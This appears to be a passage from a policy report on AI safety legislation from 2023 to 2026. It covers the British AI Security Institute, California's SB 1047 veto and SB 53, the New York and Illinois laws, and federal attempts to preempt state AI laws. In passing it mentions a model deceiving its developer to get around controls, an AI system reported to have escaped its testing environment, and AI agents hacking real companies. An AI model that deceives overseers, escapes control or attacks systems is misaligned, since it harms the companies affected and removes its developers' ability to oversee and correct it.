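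Leicht also thought that advocates had ended up with the wrong allies. In Europe, they mainly wanted the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose models, but to save the bill at the last minute they had to side with a broad civil-society coalition whose other demands were unpopular with industry and right-wing parties. Opponents could then treat safety rules as part of that coalition's program. Leicht considered the institutes the period's success because they had built expertise and met little resistance at their founding, and he wished advocates had used the first window to fund them and establish them in law. He conceded that his argument is weaker if dangerous AI arrives suddenly, without smaller accidents first, since there may then be no later window.

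The events of 2025 support part of this. Both institutes outlived the reporting duties, and the British one, which had no contested regulation attached to it, lost less than the American one. But the size of the proposals does not explain why Trump revoked Biden's order. The order required a handful of companies to report information, and Trump revoked it along with dozens of others. He would probably have revoked a more modest Biden order on AI as well. An act of Congress would have protected the reporting duties far better than more modest wording, but Congress passed no such act in 2023 or 2024.

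Some of the warnings may also have been early rather than wrong. Nearly three months after Leicht's article, Kyle told the committee chair that the capabilities most relevant to national security had shown "a clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months.

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* (2025), Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on extreme risks, listed changes of government, competing priorities and a sharper sense of rivalry as possible reasons for the loss of interest. She assumed that interest would always rise and fall, and recommended that advocates do three kinds of work at once. They can try to persuade officials and the public, prepare blueprints for when an accident or a startling new capability revives concern, and promote measures that serve a government's existing goals. These measures must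 "genuinely" serve those goals, since she thought it wrong to pass off safety policy as something else. Her examples were technology that defends against AI misuse, such as faster vaccine development, government teams able to track what AI can do, and preparation for a crisis.

The British renaming is close to a test of that last approach. Kyle's government cared about security and growth, and the institute kept its scientists, its access to models and, according to his letter, its concern with risks from AI systems themselves. People who worried about bias lost out, because that subject moved to other programs in Kyle's department. Advocates who work within a government's goals depend on its judgment of which dangers are real, and the American case is less encouraging because the new priorities there dropped loss of control from the list of named risks.

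### The missing British statute

Neither approach had given the British institute any legal power over companies. Labour had intended to provide some. According to an opinion article on PoliticsHome, Kyle had once said "we would put it on a statutory footing", referring to the voluntary codes for the most advanced AI. According to Tech Monitor, the party planned to introduce a short bill soon after taking office, requiring companies to submit their models to the institute, but the government deferred it in favor of a broader one. Asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the junior minister Feryal Clark replied that most AI should be "regulated at the point of use" and did not mention the institute's powers (*AI Security Institute*, Clark 2025).

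The government's May 2026 program for the next session contained no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". A month later MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which listed ten gaps in British AI policy. The institute's lack of any statutory power to obtain a model for testing was near the top of the list.

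## California's SB 1047: vetoed in 2024, back as SB 53 in 2025

California's legislature passed an AI bill while British ministers postponed theirs. Senate Bill 1047, introduced in February 2024 by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to switch the models off. The bill grew out of the surprise at ChatGPT and the warnings that had also led to the safety institutes, rather than any accident or scandal. A backlash against the bill came later.

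### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed by both houses, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. A company that adapted such a model took on the same duties as its original developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. The duties applied throughout a model's life.

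- **Before training**, the developer had to guard against theft, build the ability to shut the model down fully, and write a safety plan. The plan had to explain how the company would test for "critical harm" and when it would shut the model down.
- **Before release**, it had to run the tests and keep records that would let outsiders repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
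- **Afterwards**, it had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

SB 1047 defined critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved yearly updates to the thresholds.

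SB 1047 was narrower than suggested by news reports such as Michigan Public's (2024), which described it as making companies liable for harms their models caused. The attorney general could sue over a violation, but the main duty was to take reasonable care, so a company that had tested carefully and followed its plan had a defense even if someone misused its model. If a violation caused injury or property damage, or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the threshold, those limits were $10 million and $30 million.

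### The case for it and the case against

Supporters pointed out that the leading companies already said they tested for such dangers, and argued that a law would hold them to it when a competitor was about to release something first. The bill exempted anyone who trained a model for less than $100 million or adapted one for less than $10 million, and its "reasonable care" requirement is the ordinary standard of negligence law. Supporters who thought the first disaster might kill thousands saw little sense in waiting for one.

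The best objection to SB 1047 was that a model's danger depends on how it is used. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and thought lawmakers should regulate dangerous uses rather than the models themselves. There was also no reliable test for whether a model could "materially enable" a biological attack, so companies would have had to show reasonable care by a standard that did not yet exist.

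Open models, whose weights anyone can copy and modify, raised a harder problem. The bill's shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, which answered opponents' objection that nobody can switch off copies on other people's computers. But the bill also required developers to assess what strangers might do by modifying a model, and to take reasonable care over the modified copies. A cautious lawyer might well have advised against publishing the weights. That would have hurt startups, most of which the bill otherwise exempted, because many of them build on models that large companies give away. Supporters could answer that a model strangers could easily turn into a weapon ought not to be published. The two sides mostly disagreed about whether such a model was coming soon.

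### The campaign

Prominent scientists took opposite sides, so legislators could cite a well-known expert for either vote. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers most responsible for modern AI, publicly backed the bill. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, often called the "godmother of AI", argued in *Fortune* that it would harm universities, small companies and open research. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which published its models' weights, also opposed it.

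AI companies also split over the bill. OpenAI opposed it and said that Washington should set the rules. Anthropic asked for changes and gave tentative support after the legislature made some of them (Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, 2026). Earlier versions, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), would have created a state division to supervise developers and required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but legislators removed both provisions. Elon Musk, who owned an AI company that the bill might cover, supported it, while Representative Nancy Pelosi, a San Francisco Democrat like the bill's author, warned that it would damage innovation (JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth*, 2024). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator organized against it.

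Opponents had a simpler message, that the bill would hurt startups, which Californians knew, while supporters had to describe a catastrophe that had not happened. Opponents could also more easily present the bill as the work of people preoccupied with doom because one of its three sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the 2023 statement on extinction.

Polls on the bill gave contradictory results. The AI Policy Institute, a group that favors stricter rules, found 59 percent support and 20 percent opposition in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). Its question mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons, and then the worry that such laws hit small and open-source developers hardest. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 percent support and 46 percent opposition in its *August 2024 Statewide Survey Polling Memo* (2024). The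 Chamber told respondents that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state.

Net support differed by 57 points between the two polls. The Chamber told The American Prospect that its wording came from the bill, but few small startups spend $100 million training a model or $10 million adapting one. A third poll is better evidence because the institute wrote its questions with Dean Ball, a researcher skeptical of AI regulation. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that more than six in ten voters favored the bill. Most Californians probably did lean toward it once it was explained fairly, but a governor has little reason to fear voters whose opinions one sentence can reverse.

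### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by about three to one on August 28, and the Senate agreed to the final text the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) gave two main reasons. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he said might give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models could prove as dangerous. It also applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

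Newsom's first reason, that small models may be as dangerous as large ones, is hard to take at face value. Acting on it would have meant covering more models and burdening far more companies, but the law he signed a year later uses the same computing threshold and puts its main duties on fewer companies. His demand for evidence fits what he did next much better. So does a wish not to burden an industry he mentioned with pride, noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in his state.

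The veto, in Kingdon's terms, closed the decision window but left the agenda window open. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the sponsors called the veto a setback for responsible AI development and promised to keep working on legislation. Newsom had written that "safety protocols must be adopted," which gave them a public commitment to hold him to.

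### The governor's experts

Newsom asked three people to prepare a report: Li, who had opposed the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. They published a draft in March 2025 and invited comments. Bengio, who had supported the bill, was among the reviewers. The final version came out on June 17 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

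The California Report on Frontier AI Policy took no position on any bill, but it answered Newsom's demand for evidence in a way that helped Wiener. Bommasani and colleagues argued that governments can learn from simulations, red-team tests and the history of other industries, as well as from harms people have already suffered. Tobacco companies concealed what they knew about the dangers of smoking, and AI developers likewise know more about their models than anyone outside. The report therefore recommended "trust but verify", with public disclosure, whistleblower protection, independent evaluation and a system for reporting incidents.

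These recommendations did not depend on whether AI would cause a catastrophe. Even people who doubted that it would could want companies to publish what they knew, which was the first thing people who feared a catastrophe would want. SB 1047's critics also could not easily dismiss the report as alarmism, because Li had helped lead it.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener had introduced a modest new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. It protected whistleblowers and included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. The Senate passed it 37–0. In July, after the experts' report, he added duties for developers. The industry objected, and by September 5 the legislature had cut them back.

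The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the cuts to the bill. The legislature dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030. It raised the revenue above which a company counts as large from $100 million to $500 million, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust who was covered. Newsom signed the result on September 29, 2025, exactly one year after the veto. The table compares SB 1047 with the enacted text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

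| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (law since 2025) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations; main duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue | Kept, for fewer companies |
| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Company sets its own plan, publishes it and must follow it | Weakened |
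| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Weakened |
| Penalties | Up to 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost | Up to $1 million per violation | Weakened |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks | Weakened |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | Dropped |
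| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No | Dropped |
| Checks on customers of computing clusters | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Board of Frontier Models | Yes | Yearly advice from the state technology department | Dropped |
| CalCompute | Planned | Planned | Kept |
| Public report with each new model | No | Yes | New |
| Regular summaries of risks from models used inside the company | No | Yes, in confidence | New |

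Besides weakening the deadline for incident reports, SB 53 narrows what companies must report. Under SB 1047, the theft of a model's weights would have been reportable if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, theft of the weights or loss of control of a model is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company may not have to report the theft of even its most dangerous model until someone is hurt. The one exception is that a company must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

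A $1 million fine is small for a large developer, at most 0.2 percent of its yearly revenue. But a company can be fined for breaking its own published plan even if no one has been harmed, whereas the percentage penalties in SB 1047 would have applied only after a harm or an imminent threat.

Anthropic supported SB 53 and contrasted its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. The Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wanted more changes. They pointed out that the governor's own experts had warned against defining coverage by a company's size, because a small firm can build a powerful model, as DeepSeek had. Newsom had raised the same objection to SB 1047, and it applied with more force to SB 53, which he was about to sign. To address this, the law requires the technology department to recommend updated definitions every year, starting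 by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its Assembly sponsor was Alex Bores, a Manhattan Democrat and former computer engineer. As first passed, the bill set fines of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for repeat offenses, and required incident reports within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million and brought the rest of the bill close to California's law.

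Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The three laws are very similar in scope and substance, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), with one large exception. Only Illinois requires developers to pay an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditors will check whether companies keep their own safety commitments, not whether those commitments are good enough (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026).

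The Illinois audits begin in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because developers sell the same models everywhere. Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* reports that two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, supported the bill, while trade groups worried about liability and open-source work. The audits that California had deleted to satisfy opponents thus became law in Illinois ten months later. Illinois also gives companies 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, according to Particle News, the same deadline as in SB 1047. Congress could still override all three laws.

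### How state AI bills became partisan

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied the years before this fight. They surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and examined how Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed laws on particular uses of AI. Both parties supported AI regulation then, including some of the more contentious kinds. The researchers name four things that can set off a partisan split:

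- how people define the problem
- which policy tools they propose
- who takes part in the debate
- which existing field the issue becomes attached to, such as policing or consumer protection

Skilled legislators used what the paper calls "subsystem shopping". They placed an AI bill in whichever policy field had the least partisan conflict and brought in academics whom both parties trusted. The opportunity narrowed as lobbying became better coordinated and proposals moved from studying AI to regulating it. Only about 2 percent of invited legislators answered the survey, and the case studies cover only bills that passed, so they leave out failed attempts at the same tactics.

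The California votes fit this account. SB 1047 passed the Senate 32–1 in May 2024 and 30–9 in August, even though the legislature had softened it in between. The vote on SB 53 was 37–0 when the bill contained no duties to disclose risks, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final vote of 29–8. Illinois does not fit, because its law passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to MeriTalk, even with the audits included. By then two other states had tried most of the text and large developers were already complying with much of it, so a yes vote carried less risk.

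### Leading the Future against Alex Bores

In August 2025, a month before Newsom signed SB 53, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, with more than $100 million. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. As a super PAC, it may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. When Bores ran for an open congressional seat in Manhattan, the group made him its main target. Bores told voters that the spending was meant to deter other lawmakers, Newsday (2026) reported before the vote.

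Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Groups that favor AI safety rules, including one that Anthropic funds, spent $19 million supporting him. On June 23, 2026, he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, by 39 percent to 35.

It is hard to credit the super PAC with this result. Lasher had the endorsement of the retiring congressman, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that a group backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him. Rogelberg writes that Lasher was expected to win. On election night he told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from them, and he has promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also warned against reading the result as a sign that candidates would retreat from AI safety.

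Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thinks that both sides spend mainly to send a signal to other politicians. If so, the spending works when other legislators drop their bills. The first evidence went against Leading the Future, since Pritzker signed the Illinois law thirteen days after the primary, though his legislature had already voted. A member thinking of sponsoring a bill in 2027 will know that it can bring $8 million in attack advertisements, and may also know that it can bring $19 million in support. Neither sum is reassuring to a member whose voters care more about other issues, and AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance in a survey that Rogelberg cites.

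### Rescue or retreat?

SB 53 is arguably a retreat from SB 1047 because it gives California no power to block a model's release. SB 1047 would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. Under SB 53, a company may release such a model if it has published a safety plan, followed it and described the risk honestly. It can also weaken the plan, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no minimum standard for the plan, so a company that promises little can easily comply.

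Those who think SB 1047 was rescued compare SB 53 with the period after the veto, when California had no such law. Companies had made their safety promises voluntarily and could abandon them quietly. Now the attorney general can sue a company that makes a false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own safety plan. Anthropic argued that without such a rule, competing developers would be tempted to cut back on testing and disclosure. Illinois also built on SB 53's text and restored the audits, whereas Kingdon's account suggests that a weak law can close the window for a stronger one.

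It is unclear how much California had to give up, because nobody tested what Newsom would have signed. The audits might have survived there too, since developers accepted them in Illinois so soon afterwards, but developers may have accepted them only because California had already made the rest of the text familiar. The argument that SB 53 was a retreat is strongest on the ban, which no later state law is known to have restored, and weakest on audits and the deadline for incident reports, which Illinois brought back.

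The laws' sponsors do not think the laws are enough. On September 3, 2026, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents had hacked real companies, Wiener, Bores and three colleagues from New York and Illinois issued a joint statement asking the leading developers to negotiate a shared limit on the pace of development, which outsiders could verify (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*). They still wanted government action, but expected the technology to move faster than legislation could. Wiener, whose earlier bill would have let the state block a dangerous release, was now asking the companies to hold back by agreement.

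## The proposed federal block on state AI laws: defeated and brought back

Congress can override state laws, including the three on frontier AI models, a power that lawyers call preemption. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use it to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, without writing any federal rules in their place. The House passed the proposal in May, and less than six weeks later the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. The backlash was a response to the proposal itself, not to an accident or scandal, and it helped people who wanted more regulation.

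### What the ten-year moratorium would have blocked

House Republicans put the ban into President Trump's main budget bill, in a section on modernizing the federal government's computers, according to Sullivan's *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause* (2025). The ban would have stopped states, counties and cities from enforcing any law "regulating" AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The last term covered any calculation based on statistics or data analysis that produces a score, ranking or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. That could have included a formula for sorting job applicants, even if nobody called it AI.

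The House text exempted laws that mainly make AI easier to deploy, general laws that treat AI like other technology, and criminal penalties. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025) reviews which existing state laws would survive. Haykel works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that criticized the text.

- An Illinois law against discriminatory AI in hiring would probably have fallen, and so would a Utah law that makes companies disclose when a customer is dealing with AI.
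- A Texas privacy law was in doubt because it lets people opt out of automated profiling.
- New Hampshire's limits on its own agencies' use of AI would probably have survived, because they do not touch interstate commerce.

Republicans had sponsored the Utah and Texas laws. Haykel also expected the ban to stop bills such as New York's RAISE Act that cover the most advanced models. California, New York and Illinois enacted laws on those models after the Senate vote.

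### The case for one set of rules

An AI developer sells the same model everywhere, so fifty different state laws could require fifty legal reviews of one product. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, said that "AI doesn't understand state borders" and that the Constitution leaves interstate commerce to the federal government (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that he could hardly imagine complying with so many sets of rules. Supporters of the block also argued that a "patchwork" of state laws would slow American companies in their competition with China. Haykel, despite his objections, agreed that a single national rule would spare startups heavy compliance costs.

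The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, later estimated that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, but companies have to comply only with the 131 that became law.

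The patchwork argument is strongest for rules about how developers build a model, since a company can't sensibly train one version for Ohio and another for Illinois. It is weaker for rules about how employers or landlords use AI, because they already follow different state laws on hiring and housing. The moratorium did not distinguish between the two. It also included no national standard, so it would have left very little in place of the state laws it blocked.

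### From 215–214 to 99–1

The House passed the budget bill 215 to 214 on May 22, 2025. Microsoft and Meta had made the moratorium a top priority, and White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

Senate Republicans had to rewrite the ban because they were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bill pass the Senate by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but only for matters that concern the budget. They made the ban a condition of receiving federal money. The Washington Times (2025) describes an early version that would have made states accept the ban to keep receiving broadband funds, and a later one that tied it to $500 million for AI projects. In principle, a state could now have refused the money and kept its laws.

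The change didn't calm the opposition, which had grown steadily since May. State legislators and attorneys general from both parties objected, along with unions, civil rights organizations and religious groups. On June 27 seventeen Republican governors (2025), a majority of their party's governors, asked congressional leaders to remove the clause. In a letter led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, they praised the rest of the bill and Trump's aim of American dominance in AI. They then listed what their own states had done, such as Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people, and complained that Congress was burying the clause "without a thoughtful public debate".

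That same week Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who says a chatbot pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself, wrote that the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products". Other parents whose children had died after being harmed online joined the appeal.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee decided the outcome. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which the country music industry wanted because it restricts AI copies of a singer's voice. Over the last weekend of June, she and Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the commerce committee, worked out a compromise that cut the ban to five years and exempted laws protecting children and performers. But critics pointed out that states could still lose the power to enforce laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown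 and O'Brien, 2025) reports that on Monday night Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in an amendment to delete the whole provision. The Senate adopted it after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, July 1.

The 99–1 margin overstates how one-sided the fight was. Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support, and Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, one of its fiercest critics, agreed that it had looked likely to survive only hours earlier. Democrats were united against it and the Republican majority was thin, so a few defections could defeat it. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) credits the result to a "small rebellion" of Republicans. Once the rebels had enough votes, nobody gained by defending the clause, and Cruz himself voted to remove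 it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the whole budget bill, voted to keep it.

### Why child protection and states' rights prevailed

Blackburn said the provision could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). Each group had people ready to speak for it. Parents could describe a child's death and musicians could point to a law that protected their income, while the costs of a patchwork of state laws would fall on companies, mostly in the future.

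The states' rights argument also gave Republican senators a conservative reason to vote against a clause that the White House wanted. They could cite Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, and say the vote helped the president's bill. Sanders herself later called the result a win for Republican governors and for the bill. Few Democrats or safety advocates could have given the senators that political cover.

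The governors also answered the argument about China in their letter. They accepted that the country was in an industrial contest but said that Americans should not give up their health and safety to win it. Supporters of the moratorium had no comparable answer on child safety beyond exempting it, and the "undue burden" test made that exemption look unreliable.

It is difficult to tell how much these arguments mattered, because Republican leaders were still short of votes for the budget bill that night and had little reason to risk losing any over AI. With a larger Republican majority in the Senate, the same letters might have led only to more exemptions. Blackburn's own position was also narrower than a general defense of states' rights. She objected to blocking state laws before Congress had passed federal laws on children's safety and privacy, which would themselves have overridden state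 rules. Supporters of nearly every later version of the proposal have had to answer that objection.

### The defense bill and the executive order

The budget bill had been the one route that needed no Democratic votes. In November 2025, House majority leader Steve Scalise said the House was considering putting the block in the annual defense bill instead. Congress treats that bill as must-pass, but it needs 60 votes in the Senate (Lima-Strong, 2025, *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*). Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the idea "a poison pill" and promised to block it.

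Trump now campaigned openly for the measure, writing that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, describes a last-minute push by Sacks. The opposing coalition, which ranged from Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon to the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, stayed together. Early in December Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, welcomed the news.

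The White House then turned to a venue where nobody could outvote it. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order used lawsuits and money:

- The attorney general had to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court.
- States with "onerous" AI laws lost access to part of a federal broadband program, the funds not needed for building networks.

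Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI then sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a milder law based mainly on notices. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. Colorado had already been struggling with the old law, so the suits may only have sped up the change. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to preempt state laws either.

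The order did not stop other states from passing AI laws. Connecticut's governor signed a broad one in 2026 after CCIA asked him to veto it, and Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July.

### From a freeze to a trade

Obernolte, a California Republican, worked on a bill for Congress and, according to the Institute for Law & AI, spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Meanwhile, on March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework went further than the moratorium, which had included no standard, but EPIC called the framework "light on protection".

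On June 4 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its Section 121 would have barred state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States would have kept their power over how people use AI, so the ban would have covered only development, where the argument against a patchwork of state laws is strongest. In return, developers of the most advanced models would have had to publish information about their risks, report serious safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and accept checks by independent organizations.

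DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the sponsors as saying that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties". But a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and industry and labor groups had their own objections.

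On July 23 the sponsors, joined by two more Republicans and two more Democrats, introduced the part on advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. That same week, news broke that an AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment, and one of the Republican sponsors cited the escape as a reason for the bill. The preemption clause was narrower still. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. State laws protecting minors would stand, which removed the issue that had contributed most to the moratorium's defeat.

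The FRONTIER Act would in some respects be stricter than the state laws it was meant to displace. California requires a company to report the theft of a model's weights only if someone is hurt, while the federal bill would require a report even if no one is. Fines for breaking its disclosure or audit rules could reach $1 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that no state has. A developer that violated such an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day.

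| Version | What states would lose | What the federal government would add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Enforcement of most AI laws for ten years | Nothing | Passed the House |
| Final Senate text, June 2025 | The same, if they took money from a $500 million fund | Money for AI projects | Removed, 99–1 |
| Defense bill, late 2025 | Most AI laws | No new AI rules | Left out of the bill |
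| Executive order, December 2025 | Some broadband money, and any lawsuits they lost | Nothing | In force |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing models, for three years | Disclosure, incident reports, independent checks | Led to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas | The same, plus emergency powers | Being rewritten |

### Where it stood in December 2026

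No federal statute blocks state AI laws. On November 19, two weeks after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act that changes its preemption clause to "floor preemption", which would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal rules do. Trahan has not released the full text. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

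A federal floor would deny the industry most of what it wanted from preemption, because companies would still have to follow every state law stricter than the federal one. Obernolte had presented the July bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork, but a floor would not be uniform. A floor also leaves open who decides which law is more protective. A court could reasonably choose either the Illinois law or the FRONTIER Act, since Illinois requires yearly audits of whether a company keeps its own safety commitments, while the FRONTIER Act would add a deeper review for only the largest developers.

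### What kept the idea alive

The president's support mattered most. The Pentagon's betting market lost its last defender within a day, while Trump and Sacks were still in office after each defeat and could try again. But Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argued in December 2025 that Trump had made himself look weak by endorsing a measure his own party then rejected.

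The industry could also pay for a long campaign. Nathan Leamer, who ran an advocacy group financed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, visited the White House shortly before Trump endorsed the second attempt. Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman also funded Leading the Future, the super PAC that spent heavily against Alex Bores in New York.

The text was short and already written, so its supporters could attach it to any large bill moving through Congress. Being able to reuse it so easily may have hurt them. In Transformer's view, Cruz and Scalise were open to negotiation but kept starting from a near-total ban on state AI laws, which reunited their opponents each time. Late in the fight over the defense bill, Leamer endorsed a framework that, according to Transformer, would have seemed too expansive six months earlier.

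Supporters could also pursue the block through two must-pass bills, the courts, a federal agency and finally an ordinary committee bill. Opponents had another venue in the state legislatures, which kept passing laws while Congress argued, and each new law gave states more to defend. The delay also worsened the terms available to the industry. In the summer of 2025 it might have got five years with few new rules by satisfying one senator from Tennessee. By the end of 2026 the leading bill would have subjected it to federal audits and daily fines, in addition to stricter state laws.

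## Scandals that produced narrow laws: chatbots and children, and sexual deepfakes

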